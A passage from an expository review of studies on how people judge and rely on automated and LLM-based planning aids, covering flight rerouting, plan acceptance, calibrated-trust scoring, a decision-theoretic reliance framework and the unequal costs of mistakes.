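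Gombolay and colleagues also examined changes in the quality of suggestions between rounds. Participants accepted 17.6% of the computer's poor suggestions if the previous round's suggestions had been good, compared with 6.7% if they had also been poor. For the robot, the raw counts give 14.3% and 9.6%. The researchers conclude that a robot may help people adjust when advice gets better or worse. The evidence is thin, because the computer's result (p = 0.036) comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.07 in a two-sided one. The paper also swaps its names for the two kinds of error between the text and a table, so the counts are safer to compare.

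### Routes that are second or third best

Advice can also be slightly worse than the best available, as it was in the experiment by Woroch and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen volunteers with no experience of managing air traffic rerouted flights around storms. They had four minutes to reroute five flights, each with six open routes, and tried to choose the route with the highest score:

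score = 8.1 × (70 − weather) + 14 × (20 − own traffic) + 9 × (20 − neighbour's traffic) + 7.4 × (20 − delay)

Weather is a severity rating, the traffic figures are the numbers of aircraft in the volunteer's own airspace and the neighbouring one, and delay is in minutes. One more aircraft in the volunteer's own airspace therefore counts about as much as two minutes of delay. The researchers chose these weights after talking to experts.

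In some scenarios, the aid recommended one route for each flight. When it was reliable, it recommended the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. When it was unreliable, it always recommended the second- or third-best route. Volunteers could look up the details of any other route, but each lookup took three seconds. They also had to report congested sectors and deal with messages, four of each in the quieter scenarios and ten of each in the busier ones.

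Volunteers scored significantly higher with the reliable aid, and unreliable advice did more harm when they were busy. Average totals for five flights were all between about 3,950 and 4,300 points. The differences were modest partly because following the unreliable aid still gave people a fairly good route. If a researcher counted every route except the best as poor, accepting a close second would look as bad as accepting the worst route.

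Half of the volunteers had learned which combinations of algorithm and flight direction made the aid reliable. They did no better than the others when they had plenty of time, but significantly better when they were busy (p = 0.010). Their ratings of the aid's performance averaged 7.19 out of 10 in reliable scenarios and 4.03 in unreliable ones, compared with 5.46 and 4.75 for untrained volunteers. Knowing when to rely on the aid seems to have saved them from checking every route.

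The volunteers also rated how much they had relied on the aid, averaging 6.48 out of 10 when it was reliable and 4.11 when it wasn't. Most of the difference came from the trained group. Woroch and colleagues report that people relied on the aid significantly more when busy, but the two averages they give are 5.14 and 5.16, a difference too small to matter in practice.

The aid sometimes recommended three routes instead of one. A single recommendation led to better scores when the aid was reliable (p = 0.039). The researchers suggest that an unreliable aid should offer several options, but the difference between one and three recommendations was not significant when the aid was unreliable (p = 0.264). They did not report how often people chose the recommended route at each rank, which would have shown whether reliance fell gradually as the recommendations got worse.

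### Accepting plans from a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared trust in a conventional planner with trust in a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. They saw two plans from each of four planners:

- A conventional solver, whose plans were always correct.
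- A language model, GPT-4o, with one correct plan and one incorrect plan.
- The same model with an explanation of whether the plan worked and, if not, what was wrong.
- The same model with a chance to refine the plan, in which participants chose one of two steps and the model rewrote the plan from there.

Participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for correct decisions. They rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 when they first saw the plan, and again after learning whether it was correct, reading the explanation or seeing the refined version.

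| Planner | Correct decisions (of 2) | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model with refinement | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

With explanations, participants made an average of 1.76 correct decisions, significantly more than with the language model alone (p = 0.020), but their trust did not differ significantly. Refinement seemed to raise trust slightly and make decisions slightly worse, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that revised plans had been corrected.

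The researchers interpret the results as support for the idea that people evaluate plans better when the planner is more often correct, although the difference between the solver and the language model was not significant (p = 0.071). The two results are also hard to compare, because accepting both plans without reading them would score 2 out of 2 with the solver but only 1 out of 2 with the language model. Participants did worse than that baseline with the solver and better with the language model. Because the solver produced no incorrect plans, neither the acceptance rate for incorrect plans nor d′ can be calculated for it.

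The benefit of explanations is also less impressive than it looks, because each explanation stated whether the plan was correct and participants read it before deciding. They still got about 12% of decisions wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether people would use the answer when they had it. To test whether explanations improve people's own judgement, the researchers would have needed to explain the reasons for a plan without revealing whether it was correct.

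### When trust in a plan counts as calibrated

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran a larger experiment, in which 248 participants used a language-model agent that makes a plan and then carries it out with software tools. The six simulated tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which, like GPT-4o, is far behind current models.

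The researchers split participants into four groups. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, and the other half had to use it as it was. Within each half, some could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan, while others could only watch the results.

Most people who could edit the plans did so, but their edits lowered average plan quality. The edits improved the currency plan, which had combined two transactions in one step, but made all three initially perfect plans worse. The group that could intervene at both stages got the right result most often, in 56% of tasks, but this was not significantly better than the 54% for full automation.

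Participants also said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could lead to a correct outcome. To score their answers, the researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and used this formula:

calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan rated 1 to 4, and 0 otherwise

The average was 0.50, and being able to edit plans did not improve it. Three of the six initial plans were perfect and three were not, so a person would score 0.50 by trusting all six or by trusting none. The results for individual tasks are needed to tell these two cases apart. Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the perfect plans and about 87% trusted the imperfect ones. Like Ben, they accepted most plans but showed no overall ability to tell good from bad. According to He and colleagues, the neat, well-structured text may have made flawed plans look convincing.

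The researchers define a plan rated 4 as one that covers everything the user asked for but has a missing or wrong detail that one of its actions needs. Someone who trusts this plan scores 0, the same as if they had trusted a plan rated 1. That score is reasonable if the missing detail is an account number and the payment will fail, but too harsh if the agent goes on to fill in the right number.

The execution results suggest that the cutoff is in the wrong place for the question participants answered. Plans rated 5 led to a correct result 66.7% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4 and 1.8% for plans rated 1 or 2. These figures include tasks in which people could correct the agent during execution, but the big difference is clearly between ratings of 2 and 3.

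Two of the tasks show the problem more clearly. Under full automation, the credit card plan was rated 3 but worked 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan was rated 5 but worked only 6% of the time, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Under the formula, people score higher if they distrust the credit card plan and trust the trip plan. This makes sense for testing whether they could spot flaws in a plan's text, but the researchers had asked them about the outcome.

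None of the initial plans was rated 4, so a plan could get that rating only after someone had edited it. Lowering the cutoff from 5 to 4 would therefore make no difference to the groups that couldn't edit plans. Lowering it to 3 would raise their average calibrated trust from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, even if all their answers stayed the same.

### Accepting too often or accepting the wrong plans

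Even with agreed ratings of quality, a count of mistakes doesn't show whether people accept too many plans or accept about the right number but choose the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

The framework considers only cases in which the person and the aid recommend different things. The baseline is the score from the better of two fixed rules, always following the aid or always following one's own judgement. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. Between them is an intermediate score, which the ideal decision-maker would get if they had to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did. The losses are then

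reliance loss = (benchmark − intermediate score) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (intermediate score − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose Ana and Ben each have their own plan on all 100 occasions, and their plans are better than the aid's schedule only when that schedule is poor. Each right choice earns one point. The benchmark is 100, from always choosing the better plan, and the baseline is 80, from always accepting the aid's schedule. Two more supervisors, Carla and Dev, join them. Carla accepts every schedule, and Dev accepts 78 good ones and 12 poor ones.

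| Supervisor | Schedules accepted | Person's score | Intermediate score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 92 | 100 | 0% | 40% |
| Ben | 80 | 68 | 100 | 0% | 160% |
| Carla | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Dev | 90 | 86 | 90 | 50% | 20% |

Ana and Ben accept the ideal number of schedules, so all of their losses come from accepting the wrong ones. Carla's losses come entirely from accepting too many. Dev has both problems, but would gain more from accepting fewer schedules than from getting better at telling good schedules from bad ones.

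The two losses alone don't determine what advice to give. Ben, for example, has no reliance loss, but if nobody can teach him to recognise poor schedules, he would gain 12 points by accepting every schedule, even though this would take him further from the ideal acceptance rate.

The framework can change the interpretation of an experiment. In one experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the system more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more, so a general warning to trust it less would probably have done little good. In another experiment, on spotting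 fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by overruling it. We can't learn much from such an experiment about how well people and AI systems work together.

Estimating the benchmark is the hardest part. In the example, the ideal decision-maker always knows which schedules are poor. In reality, two schedules can look identical to everyone beforehand, and one can turn out badly. If every case is different, calculating the benchmark directly from the results gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight and exaggerates people's discrimination loss. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping similar cases, at the risk of ignoring details that a good judge would use. Long schedules are rarely alike, so the choice of method would matter a great deal. The framework also requires a person's own plan for comparison,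 and asking people to plan first takes effort and has side effects.

### Who decides that a plan is good

These measures all depend on a standard of quality, which differed between the experiments. Woroch and colleagues used a scoring formula, which was fair because they had told the volunteers to maximise it. Gombolay and colleagues used a model of other nurses' decisions, which obstetric staff had reviewed. They caution that a high acceptance rate doesn't prove the advice is good. Nurses might accept a suggestion because it matches a habit they share with the seven colleagues whose decisions trained the model.

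Outcomes depend partly on luck, even though they may seem a more objective standard. If Ana accepts an excellent schedule and a machine breaks down an hour later, her decision was still a good one. Researchers using the decision-theoretic framework therefore judge people by what they could reasonably have expected when they decided. Some researchers call this strategy-graded reliance, as opposed to outcome-graded reliance.

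Mistakes in the quality ratings also make people look worse at judging plans than they are. Suppose the experts who rate Ana's schedules mislabel 5 of the 80 good ones as poor and 5 of the 20 poor ones as good. If their mistakes are unrelated to her decisions, she will appear to accept about 90% of the good schedules and 39% of the poor ones. Her d′ falls from 2.5 to 1.6, although her decisions are the same. If two experts rated the schedules independently, researchers could at least see how often they disagree.

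Any cutoff between good and poor is also somewhat arbitrary when quality varies by degrees. B-A-C, with an optimality gap of 5.9%, is poor if the cutoff is 5% but good if it is 10%. Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting acceptance rates for several ranges of the gap, or by plotting the chance of acceptance against the gap. A good judge's curve falls steeply as schedules get worse, while Ben's would be flat. If a study needs a single cutoff, the researchers should choose it before they see the results and check whether another would change their conclusions.

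### Edited plans

Conditional acceptance rates treat every edit as a refusal, which can give people credit they don't deserve. Suppose lower scores are better, the best possible score is 17, and the aid suggests C-B-A, which scores 24. One supervisor changes it to B-C-A, which scores 17, and another changes it to C-A-B, which scores 29. Both count as relying on the aid appropriately because they refused a poor schedule, even though the second supervisor made it worse.

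For edited schedules, it is more informative to measure how much of the avoidable loss the person removed:

share of loss removed = (score of the suggestion − score after editing) / (score of the suggestion − best possible score)

This is 100% for B-C-A, 86% for B-A-C and −71% for C-A-B. The formula doesn't work if the suggestion is already optimal, because there is no loss to remove. In that case, the researcher can report how much worse the edits made the plan. Calling the edits underreliance would be misleading if they barely affected the score.

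The decision-theoretic framework has a similar limitation because it assumes that people choose either their own recommendation or the aid's. Someone who combines the best parts of both schedules could do better than the framework's ideal decision-maker.

### Mistakes with different costs

Counting appropriate decisions also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose another supervisor, Ella, accepts 64 of the 80 good schedules and only 1 of the 20 poor ones. She and Ana both have a d′ of 2.5, but Ella is more cautious, so she makes 83 appropriate decisions compared with Ana's 92.

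Whether Ella's caution is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If accepting a poor schedule costs $1,000 in late deliveries and refusing a good one costs $20 of a planner's time, Ana's mistakes cost $4,080 and Ella's cost $1,320. Ella's mistakes cost less in total whenever accepting a poor schedule costs more than four times as much as refusing a good one. At $1,000 and $20, a supervisor should accept a schedule only if the chance that it is poor is below about 2%.

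Poor plans also differ in how much harm they do. The labour-ward experiment counted accepting a suggestion to put a patient in an occupied room as one error, the same as agreeing to send a patient to triage straight after surgery. On a real ward, staff would discover the occupied room as soon as they opened the door, but they might not notice the triage mistake until the patient needed care that triage couldn't provide.
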